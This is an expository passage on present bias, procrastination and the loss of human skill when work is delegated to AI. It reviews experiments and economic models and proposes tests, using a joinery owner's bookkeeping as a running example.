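In *Present-bias, procrastination and deadlines in a field experiment*, Bisin and Hyndman (2019) asked students at New York University to put long lists of made-up words in alphabetical order. Some had a week to do one list for $20, while others had two weeks to do three lists for $15 each. Beforehand, the students estimated how likely they were to finish.

| Group | Average forecast of finishing | Share who finished |
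|---|---|---|
| One list, no earlier deadline | 91% | 46% |
| One list, could set an earlier deadline | 86% | 57% |
| Three lists, all versions | 83% to 90% (all three lists) | 30% to 38% (third list) |

Students were badly overconfident, but present bias explains only some of this. Most of them made a mistake on their first attempt, and about 62% of those never tried again. Students who gave up on the first of three lists almost always ignored the second. Bisin and Hyndman found the same rate of giving up among students with and without signs of present bias, so they treat a lack of perseverance as a separate weakness. The joinery's owner might likewise start on the books one Friday, find that her totals don't match the bank's, and leave the AI in charge.

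Bisin and Hyndman classify students rather than estimating β, reasoning that someone who wants a binding deadline probably expects to need one. About half of the students who could set their own deadlines for three lists did so, and they tended to describe themselves as less conscientious and more impatient. The researchers then looked for the same self-descriptions among all their students and classed 42% as present-biased. With a single list, these students finished noticeably later than the others, although about as many had finished by the end of the week. With three lists, the two groups worked at the same pace.

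A fully naive person sees no need for a deadline, so this method can't distinguish her from someone without any bias. The 42% therefore had some awareness of the problem, and the experiment can't show how many others were biased but unaware of it.

The deadlines didn't help much, either. Among students with three lists, those who could set deadlines finished 37% of their lists, compared with 47% for those who had no earlier deadline. Bisin and Hyndman argue that students underestimated their self-control when they had several lists to do and overestimated their ability to get a list right, so they set deadlines that left too little time to correct mistakes. A firm that imposes a date for taking a task back should therefore leave time for a failed first attempt.

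### Does experience teach people about their bias?

The owner has plenty of failed plans to learn from. Suppose she begins 95% sure that she will do the books as planned unless something comes up, which happens in three weeks out of ten, and 5% sure that she will never do them. If she counted every failed week as evidence, her confidence that she will do them would drop to about 34% after three weeks and 4% after five. She would realize that she will probably never do the books before the job had grown by more than a tenth.

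People don't seem to learn quickly that they will keep putting things off. The participants in Augenblick and Rabin's experiment faced the same kind of choice for seven weeks and, as a group, still recognised less than a quarter of their bias towards the present. One likely reason is that each delay has its own excuse, such as a busy Friday, and people who accept the excuse don't learn that they tend to delay.

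The gym records suggest that it also matters what happens when a person does nothing. Some members had an annual contract, which simply ended after 12 months. Those who renewed went to the gym 5.98 times a month in their second year, while the original group had averaged 4.36 in the first. Many people who seldom went had evidently noticed and let the contract end. (Only 35 members paying full price were observed in the second year, but the pattern is the same among all annual members.)

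Monthly members had the same chance to notice how seldom they went. If those who seldom went had left, the remaining members' average should have risen, but it fell from 4.36 visits in the first six months to 3.63 in the next six. After 14 months, monthly members were 17% more likely than annual members to still be enrolled, although they could have left at any time. Experience seems to have helped only the annual members, who had to decide again whether to stay.

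Most AI subscriptions, like the monthly contract, renew until the customer cancels. If the joinery's bookkeeping service ended every December unless the owner renewed it, she would have to decide each year whether to keep it. But if she let it lapse, she would have to do the books herself whether or not she had relearned how, so a lapse would be riskier than with a gym membership.

Reclaiming a task also gives people less to learn from than going to the gym does. Someone who exercises regularly can compare dozens of plans with what she did. The owner will take back her books at most once, and until she does, she can't find out whether 20 hours was a good estimate. She might also notice few of her failures. If she remembers the plan only when the quarterly tax return is due, and each time intends to act the following week, she will have noticed only five failures by week 65, three weeks after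 the last point at which she would still have done the job.

### Chess students with a help button

The best evidence on whether people can restrain their own use of AI comes from chess. Stefanos Poulidis of the business school INSEAD ran an experiment with Hamsa Bastani and Osbert Bastani, who had worked on the study of Turkish maths pupils. For 12 weeks, more than 200 chess club members trained on a platform that adjusted its play to their level. According to the project's website, *AI-Enabled Chess Training*, everyone got the same automatic alerts when a position contained an important opportunity, and the same feedback after moving. A randomly chosen group also got a button that revealed the best move.

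Students without the button improved by 64% and students with it by 30%. The gap remained when the researchers tested them again some weeks later, according to Knowledge at Wharton, the magazine of Bastani's business school. In INSEAD Knowledge's *How On‑Demand AI Assistance Undermines Learning*, Poulidis writes that the harm came from asking for help with positions that were hard but within the student's reach. Students lost little by asking about trivial or hopeless positions. Students with the button also played 24% fewer training games, and many said pressing it made training less rewarding.

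Students pressed the button about five times a game in the first week and 11 times in the last. Yet many knew this was bad for them. "Using the option won't win me games against humans later on", one student told the researchers. Stronger players overused the button as well. More motivated students lost less learning, but they still learned less than they would have without the button.

Poulidis says that the students "weren't naive about AI's risks", but they might have been naive in the economists' sense. A naive person can know exactly how a bad habit harms her and still believe that she is about to stop. A student could know that the button was harming her game, press it in a difficult position, and expect to manage without it in the next one.

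It is hard to believe she would keep expecting this through 12 weeks of pressing the button more and more. A sophisticated student would have foreseen the increase, but then it is puzzling that she held back early on. If she knew she would end up relying on the button, she would have gained little by saving it for special occasions in the first week.

Students may have changed type during the training. They may have expected at first to use the button sparingly, noticed that they didn't, and concluded that holding back today was pointless because they would give in tomorrow. This would be the pessimism effect from O'Donoghue and Rabin's work on addiction. Alternatively, thinking may have felt more tedious the more often students skipped it, as Liu and colleagues suggested about people who had just lost their AI assistant. In that case, a student's use would rise even if her β and her knowledge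 of it stayed the same.

The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations because the surveys and interviews about what students knew took place after the training, when students could look back on 12 weeks of pressing the button. Researchers could tell the types apart by asking students in week three how often they expected to press it in week four.

### Misjudging one's own use of AI

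Yu, Cheng and colleagues (2026) come closer to comparing what people say about their use of AI with what they do, in the experiments reported in *The efficiency-gain illusion*. They gave 2,691 Americans small tasks such as adding 27 and 56, finding a spelling mistake or writing a thank-you note. On average, one group said they would choose AI for 33% of the tasks. Another group, who had a chatbot next to the answer box, used it for 47%. On the easier versions of the tasks, the figures were 20% and 38%.

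The experiment shows a gap between how people want to work and how they work when help is one click away, which is the kind of gap that present bias produces. It doesn't show that people are naive about this gap, because the researchers asked the first group how they would *prefer* to do each task. Someone can prefer to do her own arithmetic and know that she will ask the chatbot. The two groups also consisted mostly of different people, so the experiment doesn't show any individual breaking a plan.

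People also overestimated how much time the AI would save them. They expected to save 55.7 seconds per task and saved 7.5. They closely predicted how long they would take unaided (99 seconds, against an actual 93.7), but thought working with the AI would take half as long as it did. On the easier tasks, using the AI took 10 seconds longer than working unaided, because typing or pasting the question took longer than answering it.

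*Cognitive offloading and the speedup illusion in human-AI interaction* (Yu, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports a companion experiment with 1,237 people that found the same overestimate of speed. Work with the AI took as long on average as work without it, but felt 0.6 points easier on a seven-point scale of effort. People may have thought they saved time because they judged time by effort.

This also weakens the case that people are making a mistake. If they care more about saving effort than saving time, they are getting what they want. But the evidence is mixed, since in the larger study people who were free to choose and picked the AI reported slightly more effort than those who worked alone.

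Using the AI did not correct these beliefs. Yu and colleagues had some people do two tasks with AI and others do two without, then let everyone choose whether to use AI on the next tasks. Those who had just used AI chose it for 44.5% of those tasks, compared with 27.7% for the others, and were less likely to agree that working alone was faster. This all happened in one session, so it may be only a brief habit.

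The tasks took under five minutes and the chatbot ran on GPT-4o, an older model. Today's systems can save a great deal of time on long tasks. But professionals have also overestimated the time AI saves them on longer work. Yu and colleagues cite a 2025 trial by Becker and colleagues in which software developers expected AI to speed them up but took 19% longer with it. Better tools may have removed the slowdown since, but that wouldn't mean developers have become better at judging how much time they save.

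An error like this would make the joinery's owner underestimate the benefit of control. Suppose she spends an hour a week writing instructions to the AI and checking its entries, and doesn't count it. She would think that doing the books herself would gain her one hour a week, when it would gain her two. If she knew the true figure, the longest job she would do right away would rise from 2.4 hours to 4.7, but she would still put off a 20-hour job.

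### The experiment that is missing

None of these studies measures procrastination over reclaiming a delegated task. The gym members were ending a contract, and the students were doing a chore that nobody had ever done for them. The chess players and Yu's participants kept handing over small tasks, and the researchers never gave them the option of making an effort to take the work back. It is reasonable to expect people to be as present-biased about retraining as about transcription, but so far this is an assumption.

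Counting how many firms take their books back would not test it. Many owners are glad to leave the work with the AI, and from outside they look exactly like naive owners who mean to reclaim it next week. Dates alone don't reveal much even among people who do act. Bisin and Hyndman point out that people with and without present bias both wait for a convenient moment, and differ only in how convenient it has to be. An experiment would therefore need to record what people expect and what they would pay for, as well as what they do. With the joinery's usual figures (a β of 0.7 and a 20-hour job that grows by 2% a week), four kinds of owner would answer as follows in week 0:

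| Owner | When she says she will reclaim the books | When she does | What a binding date next week is worth to her |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unbiased, wants them back | Now | Week 0 | Nothing |
| Naive | Next week | Never | Nothing |
| Sophisticated | Week 4 | Week 4 | About 2.5 hours of work |
| Prefers to leave them with the AI | Never | Never | Nothing |

Researchers could recruit a few hundred small firms that had recently delegated the same task to AI, and pay each firm a fixed sum for every month in which someone there passed a short test of doing the task unaided. The researchers would then know the minimum benefit of regaining control. If the payment were large enough that an unbiased owner would start retraining at once, an owner who said she wanted the money but kept postponing would be procrastinating.

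At the start, each owner would choose how many hours of retraining to do today and how many to do a month later, at several rates of pay. The difference gives β, as it did with transcription. She would also predict what she would choose when the month was up. Comparing that prediction with her actual choice shows how much of her bias she knows about. This can be done outside a laboratory. In *Who Chooses Commitment?*, Carrera, Royer and colleagues (2019) similarly estimated people's actual and perceived self-control problems from the gym attendance of 1,248 people.

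Some owners, picked at random, would get a weekly reminder, to distinguish putting the job off from forgetting it. Others would have to wait three, 12 or 24 months before they could start retraining, which would measure g in the same way as the hospital trial suggested earlier.

Such a trial would take more than two years, and AI would change a good deal in the meantime. The chess platform could answer part of the question sooner. Each Sunday, students would predict how often they would press the button in the coming week and could choose to have it removed for that week. A naive student would see no reason to give it up, while a sophisticated one might. If many students predicted their use correctly and still kept the button, they would fit neither type.

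In both experiments, asking people every week when they will act may teach them that they keep putting it off. To test for this, the researchers would have to ask half of the participants only once, at the beginning, and see whether those asked weekly reclaimed the task sooner.

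## Can people get stuck without any present bias?

The joinery's owner might leave her books with the AI for years because she keeps putting off the work of taking them back, because she has worked out that this is the best arrangement, or because she is doing what every other firm in the county does. An outsider couldn't tell these reasons apart. In 2026 several research teams published models in which people lose skill to AI and may never regain it, although nobody in the models has present bias (β = 1).

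### A person who sees the loss coming

Caosun and Aral study someone who knows exactly how fast her skill will fade and chooses how much work to give to an AI. Let u be the share of her work that she delegates and s her unaided skill. Her output is

y = (1 − u)s + (a + ms − ku)u

The first term is the work she does herself. In the second term, a is what the AI contributes regardless of who uses it, and m measures how much its output depends on the user's skill. The term ku reflects that people delegate the easiest tasks first, so each further task brings a smaller gain. Her skill follows the law of forgetting and relearning, with the same rate λ for both, so someone who delegates half of her work ends up with half of her skill.

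The simplest case is m = 1, in which the AI helps novices and experts equally and output becomes s + au − ku². Delegating slightly more raises her output by a straight away, but it also costs her skill, and with it some output in later years. If she discounts the future at a yearly rate r, which represents ordinary patience just as δ does, she will use the AI only if

a > λ/(r + λ)

With λ = 0.3 and r = 0.1, values that Caosun and Aral use in an illustration, the threshold is 0.75. If a and k are both 1, her best choice is to delegate an eighth of her work. Her output rises by 11% at once and then declines as her skill fades. After about seven years it is back to its level before she had the AI, and in the long run it is 1.6% below that level.

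She expected all this and chose it anyway, because the gains come first. At her discount rate, using the AI is worth about eight more weeks of output than never using it. The same happens for any a between 0.75 and 1.25, while above 1.25 the AI raises her output permanently. A more patient person faces this kind of long-run loss over a narrower range of a, between 0.97 and 1.03 if r is 0.01.

In year seven she could still stop using the AI. Her output would drop by 11% that day, and she would need 2.3 years to regain half of her missing skill. She estimates that stopping would lose her eight weeks of output, the same as refusing the AI at the start would have, so she keeps using it. Unlike the naive owner of the joinery, who plans every week to stop, she never plans to.

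Caosun and Aral conclude that telling people about skill loss won't prevent it. That follows from their assumptions, but the loss in this example is small, and the person has chosen it knowingly. They also assume that using AI never builds skill and that the AI doesn't improve, and their values of λ and r are illustrative, not measured. A λ of 0.3 a year makes relearning very slow, whereas at the rate assumed for the joinery, the owner would regain half of her missing skill in seven weeks.

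### When a manager decides

In this model, a person who chooses her own use of AI can't end up worse off than without it, since she could have refused it. This isn't guaranteed when somebody else chooses for her. Caosun and Aral compare a manager who expects to stay for three years (r = 0.33) with a worker planning a ten-year career (r = 0.1). In their example, the AI helps skilled workers more (m = 1.3). The manager has the worker delegate 26% of her work instead of the 14% she would have chosen, and her skill settles at 0.75 instead of 0.86.

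The simpler case with m = 1 shows how the worker can lose overall. Suppose a is 0.8. The worker would delegate only 2.5% of her work, because 0.8 is barely above her threshold of 0.75. The manager will be gone before most of the skill loss shows up in the results, so his threshold is 0.48, and he has her delegate 16%. By his reckoning the firm gains about four weeks of output, but by hers she loses about nine weeks compared with never having had the AI. Caosun and Aral call this the augmentation trap.

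Their calculation treats the worker as if she earned whatever she produced. On a fixed salary she would feel the loss only when she looked for another job. She may also value her skill for reasons the firm doesn't share, such as being able to change employers or understand things by herself, and this makes the trap more likely. Caosun and Aral expect software engineers in a city with many employers to resist losing their skills more than engineers in a company town.

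Workers who say they want to practise by hand and then don't aren't always procrastinating, though it can easily look that way. In Ehsan and colleagues' study, a physicist asked for practice time, but an administrator turned down the request.

### Copying colleagues

In Lambiotte's model, nobody looks ahead. Each person occasionally compares herself with a randomly chosen colleague and is more likely to copy his way of working if he is doing better. Someone who works by hand produces output equal to her skill, s, and someone who uses AI produces output b.

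In a workforce of experts, whose skill is 1, AI spreads only if b is above 1. Forgetting doesn't affect this threshold, because the experts haven't lost any skill yet. If nobody ever forgot, people would also return to working by hand as soon as b fell below 1. But once everybody relies on AI and has forgotten the job, a person who stops using AI starts with no skill, and nobody has reason to copy her. She improves week by week, but she keeps comparing herself with AI users and may go back to AI before she catches up.

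Lambiotte shows that working by hand spreads only if her skill, averaged over the time she holds out, is greater than b. If she relearns at the rate λ_H and gives up at an average rate w, that average is

λ_H/(λ_H + w)

In Lambiotte's main case, people reconsider about once a week, λ_H is 0.2 and w is about 0.5, which gives an approximate threshold of 0.29. The exact threshold is higher, at 0.32, because the people who are doing worst give up soonest. A workforce of experts would therefore not adopt an AI with b = 0.6, but a workforce that already depends on it would keep using it.

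The forgetting rate λ_A does not appear in the formula, since someone who has forgotten everything starts from zero however long the forgetting took. Doubling the relearning rate λ_H raises the threshold for returning from 0.32 to 0.49, so people will go back even if the AI is worth nearly half an expert's output. Lambiotte infers that training the people who return would make a return more likely, whereas tools that only slow the loss of skill would not change the threshold.

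Groups slip into dependence more easily when people forget faster. With b = 0.6, Lambiotte finds that once the share of AI users passes a tipping point, the rest tend to follow. The tipping point is 71% if people forget half as fast as they relearn, 59% if the two rates are equal, and 48% if they forget twice as fast. These figures apply to groups whose skills have had time to adjust. In other groups, the outcome also depends on who has the skill. In simulations of groups with the same share of AI users and the same average skill, some returned to manual work and others ended up with everyone using AI. Skill mattered about three times as much when the people who had it were still working by hand.

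### A temporary price cut

Suppose b, the value of AI to its users, is normally 0.6 and most of the workforce works by hand. The vendor then cuts its price, which raises b to 1.2. AI users now do better than experts, so their colleagues copy them and begin to lose their skills. When the price goes back up, b returns to 0.6. But few people still work by hand, and many of them have only just returned to it and are out of practice, so AI users see little reason to copy them.

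In Lambiotte's simulations, a 15-week price cut never had a permanent effect. A 16-week cut locked the group in 30% of the time, and a 17-week cut did so every time. If people forget faster, a shorter price cut is enough. The critical length is 37 weeks when the forgetting rate is a quarter of the relearning rate, and 11 weeks when it is four times the relearning rate.

This lock-in depends on people not looking ahead. Someone with no skill who stopped using the AI would match its output in less than five weeks and make up her early losses by the twelfth. From then on she would gain two fifths of an expert's output every week. An unbiased person who thought a year ahead would stop using the AI. A naive person would see the same advantage but plan to start next week, so imitation and procrastination could together keep her using the AI.

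Lambiotte hasn't calibrated the model with data, and the thresholds depend on the model's assumptions. If AI output loses value as more people use the same tools, people return more readily. The range in which a group can get stuck is also much narrower if the AI works better for skilled users.

### Paying people to be able to step in

A firm may want its staff to be able to do a task even when it doesn't want to take the task back from the AI. Singh, Ghosh and Dai (2026), in *Managing the Human Fallback*, ask when a firm would give up output to maintain that ability. They consider workers who are worse at the task than the AI, so every hour they spend on it reduces the firm's output now. In return, they can take over when the AI fails.

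In the basic version of the model, workers can't move to another firm, and the firm chooses their skill level for the next period. More skill means more output when the AI fails, but also higher wages. With the values from one of Singh and colleagues' illustrations, the firm aims for a skill of 0.25 if it expects the AI to fail 35% of the time and 0.08 if it expects failures 30% of the time. If it expects them less than about 10% of the time, it doesn't pay for any skill.

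The AI's performance when it works doesn't affect this decision, because the worker's skill matters only while the AI is down. The firm also involves its least skilled workers most, since they gain the most from practice and their wages are low. It lets more skilled workers lose skill as long as they stay above the target.

A more reliable AI also makes skill harder to keep. Let p be the chance that the AI fails. The share of the work that has to pass through a worker to keep her skill constant is

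e/(e + ℓp)

where e is how fast skill erodes when the AI does the work and ℓ is how fast the worker learns by being involved. With e = 0.3 and ℓ = 0.5, the share is 57% if the AI fails 45% of the time and 92% if it fails 5% of the time. Rarer failures leave her with less practice and give the firm less reason to pay for it.

If workers can change employers and every firm pays the same wage for the same skill, a firm can attract people by offering work that improves their skills. Extra skill raises future pay most for workers who are already nearly as good as the AI, so the firm may now involve its best workers more than its weakest. In that case, a more capable AI makes firms involve people more. But when workers give little weight to what a job would teach them, firms invest less in skills than if nobody could leave, because a rival may get the benefit.

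The joinery's owner can make a similar estimate. Suppose being able to step in were the only benefit of taking back the books, and she expected the AI to fail once in two years. Without present bias, she would spend the 20 hours only if she would otherwise lose at least 21 hours to a failure. If she also had to practise for three hours every fourth week to stay ready, that threshold would rise to about 100 hours. A small firm that can hire an accountant in an emergency might reasonably leave the books with the AI.

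AccComp's depreciation program made very few mistakes, so a firm following this model would have kept nobody ready to take over the task. But staff had to do it again because managers replaced the program. A realistic estimate of p therefore has to include the chance that a vendor closes, raises its price or loses a contract, and those disruptions may last far longer than an ordinary fault.

### Short-sighted users and tipping points

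Huang and Vishnoi assume that people delegate more when the AI's recent results beat their own, and less when their own are better. If the share of delegated work were fixed, skill would always settle at a single level. Because the share responds to results, people end up with either full skill and no delegation or no skill and complete delegation, depending on where they start.

With their standard values, a person exactly as skilled as the AI loses her skill if she starts by delegating more than a third of her tasks when the AI's skill is 0.5, or more than a ninth when it is 0.8. The better the AI, the sooner its results overtake those of a person whose skill has begun to decline.

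Caosun and Aral get a similar split without any short-sightedness. In their model, when AI helps unskilled workers most, a well-informed decision-maker lets workers who start below about a third of their potential delegate everything, while those who start above that line keep practising and reach full skill. A manager with a slightly shorter horizon raises the line, so a worker who starts just above the original line can end up with no skill, even though she would have chosen to become an expert.

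Aouad, Lykouris and Zhong (2026), in *Human-AI Productivity Paradoxes*, describe a different way the loss can arise. In their model, people choose how much effort to put in, and skill grows with effort. At any given skill level, more help from AI never lowers a person's output. But people respond by trying less, so over time more of them have low skill and average output can fall. They report that most of their findings also hold when people look ahead.

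In *The enrichment paradox*, Park, Kim and Han (2026) find that people's long-run skill collapses when AI passes about 0.85 on a scale where 1 is expert human performance. In their simulations, skill stays above 0.8 while the AI's rating is below 0.80, but it is 0.59 at a rating of 0.85 and 0.16 at 0.90. They also find that the loss is almost irreversible.

The second result follows largely from an assumption. Park and colleagues make the speed of learning depend on the skill a person already has, so someone with none learns about 25 times more slowly than someone halfway to full skill. Under the law used for the joinery, beginners learn fastest. Real learning may fall between the two, but people do learn bookkeeping from scratch, and former bookkeepers would probably relearn it faster than beginners learn it. Park and colleagues set their forgetting rates from one result in each of four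 fields and concede that this leaves no data to test the model. One of those results is a test that 38% of pilots failed, which they treat as a 38% loss of skill. They also fit the model to mathematics scores from 15 countries, with internet use standing in for delegation, but scores can fall for many other reasons while internet use rises.

### The case for leaving the task with the AI

The joinery example assumed that the owner would gain by taking back her books, but that assumption is fragile. Doing the books is worth four hours a week to her and takes three, so her net benefit of control, v, is only one hour a week. If an hour in the workshop is worth a third more than she thought, v is zero, and she would be right to leave the books with the AI even if reclaiming them took no effort.

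Improvement in the AI weakens the case further. The 99 hours of gains assume that v stays at one hour a week forever. If she expects better software to reduce v steadily to zero within about 11 months, the gains total less than the 20 hours she would have to spend. She might therefore notice a real lack of control this year and still be right not to act on it.

Caosun and Aral find that complete delegation is best even in the long run when the AI does the whole job better than a fully skilled person could, and they suggest this may apply to tasks such as data entry and routine letters. They add that a worker may gain other skills while losing the old one, which their model leaves out. For example, a programmer who no longer writes routine code might get better at designing systems and judging what the AI produces.

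The accounting manager at AccComp made much the same case when he said that margins in his trade were too thin for manual work. He may well have been right about his own firm. But he could count the hours saved every month, while the benefits of knowing the work, such as noticing a wrong figure or bargaining with a supplier, show up rarely and are easy to overlook. Leaving them out overstates the case for using the AI, even when nobody is present-biased.

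Firms can also each make the right decision for themselves and end up worse off together. If every firm delegates the same task, the outside experts disappear, and Caosun and Aral note that no single firm has an incentive to prevent this. The joinery's owner has little reason to worry while accountants are plentiful, but the few remaining experts in a specialised field may be worth keeping even if each employer would save money by letting its own go.

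### Telling procrastination from a sound decision

Each explanation implies something different about what people plan and what would change their behaviour.

| Why the AI still has the task | Does the person plan to take it back? | What would change her behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| She is naive about her present bias | Yes, always soon | A last possible date |
| She foresaw the loss and accepted it | No | A worse or more expensive AI |
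| Her manager looks only a few years ahead | She may want to, but the manager doesn't | Judging the manager on later years |
| She copies her colleagues | Only after seeing others do well by hand | Successful colleagues who work without AI |
| The AI seldom fails | No | More frequent failures |
| The AI does the task better | No | Little, unless she values control more |

Repeatedly failing to carry out a plan is the clearest sign of procrastination, though everyone drops a plan now and then. Suppose an owner says every month that there is an 80% chance she will take back the books within a month. If she judges her chances correctly, she will fail five times in a row only about once in 3,000 cases. If many owners fail five times in a row, they are misjudging their chances.

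Even then, present bias isn't the only possible cause. *Competitive Credit and Present Bias* (2026) describes borrowers whose patience varies at random but whose preferences are otherwise consistent. A fully naive person is the extreme case, certain that she will be patient next time. In the joinery, an owner who was patient in half of all weeks, and knew it, would often postpone the books, but the chance that she would still be postponing them after ten weeks is about one in a thousand. A long run of failures is therefore evidence against this explanation, though two or three are not. The distinction also matters for judging the loss, because the unbiased planner may be the wrong standard if her preferences are consistent.

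Regret is weaker evidence of present bias. After ten years, Caosun and Aral's well-informed worker has enjoyed her gains and is left with less skill, so she may well wish she had never used the AI, but she would make the same choice again from the same starting point. An owner can likewise regret a sound decision because the vendor later tripled its price. Her regret is stronger evidence if she wishes she had acted in a particular month, given only what she knew then, and also thought so at the time. Someone whose manager made the decision may regret the outcome just as much without having postponed anything.

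A deadline is a better way to tell the explanations apart because it changes what people do. Suppose the maker of the joinery's old accounting program announces that it will delete all records in three months. An owner who prefers to leave the books with the AI will let the date pass. An unbiased owner who wanted them back would have reclaimed them long ago. A naive owner will probably act in the last week, unless the job has grown too large. Researchers could compare firms that face such a date with similar firms that don't, and look for a rush to reclaim the work just before it.

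Some of the people in that rush will have had good reason to wait, for example because they expected software that would make the job quicker. Those people will do the job when the software arrives, while a procrastinator will still put it off. The deadline test can also miss procrastinators, since the joinery's naive owner lets the deadline pass if it comes late enough. A firm that has ignored a deadline after many years of delegation may therefore have been procrastinating for most of those years.

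Changing a distant reward is another way to test the cause. Caosun and Aral suggest randomly assigning some managers to bonuses based on several years' results and others to short-term bonuses. If short horizons are the cause, the managers with long-term bonuses should give less work to AI wherever its use lowers long-run output. This change would do little for a naive procrastinator, because a larger reward years from now would only strengthen her intention to start next week.
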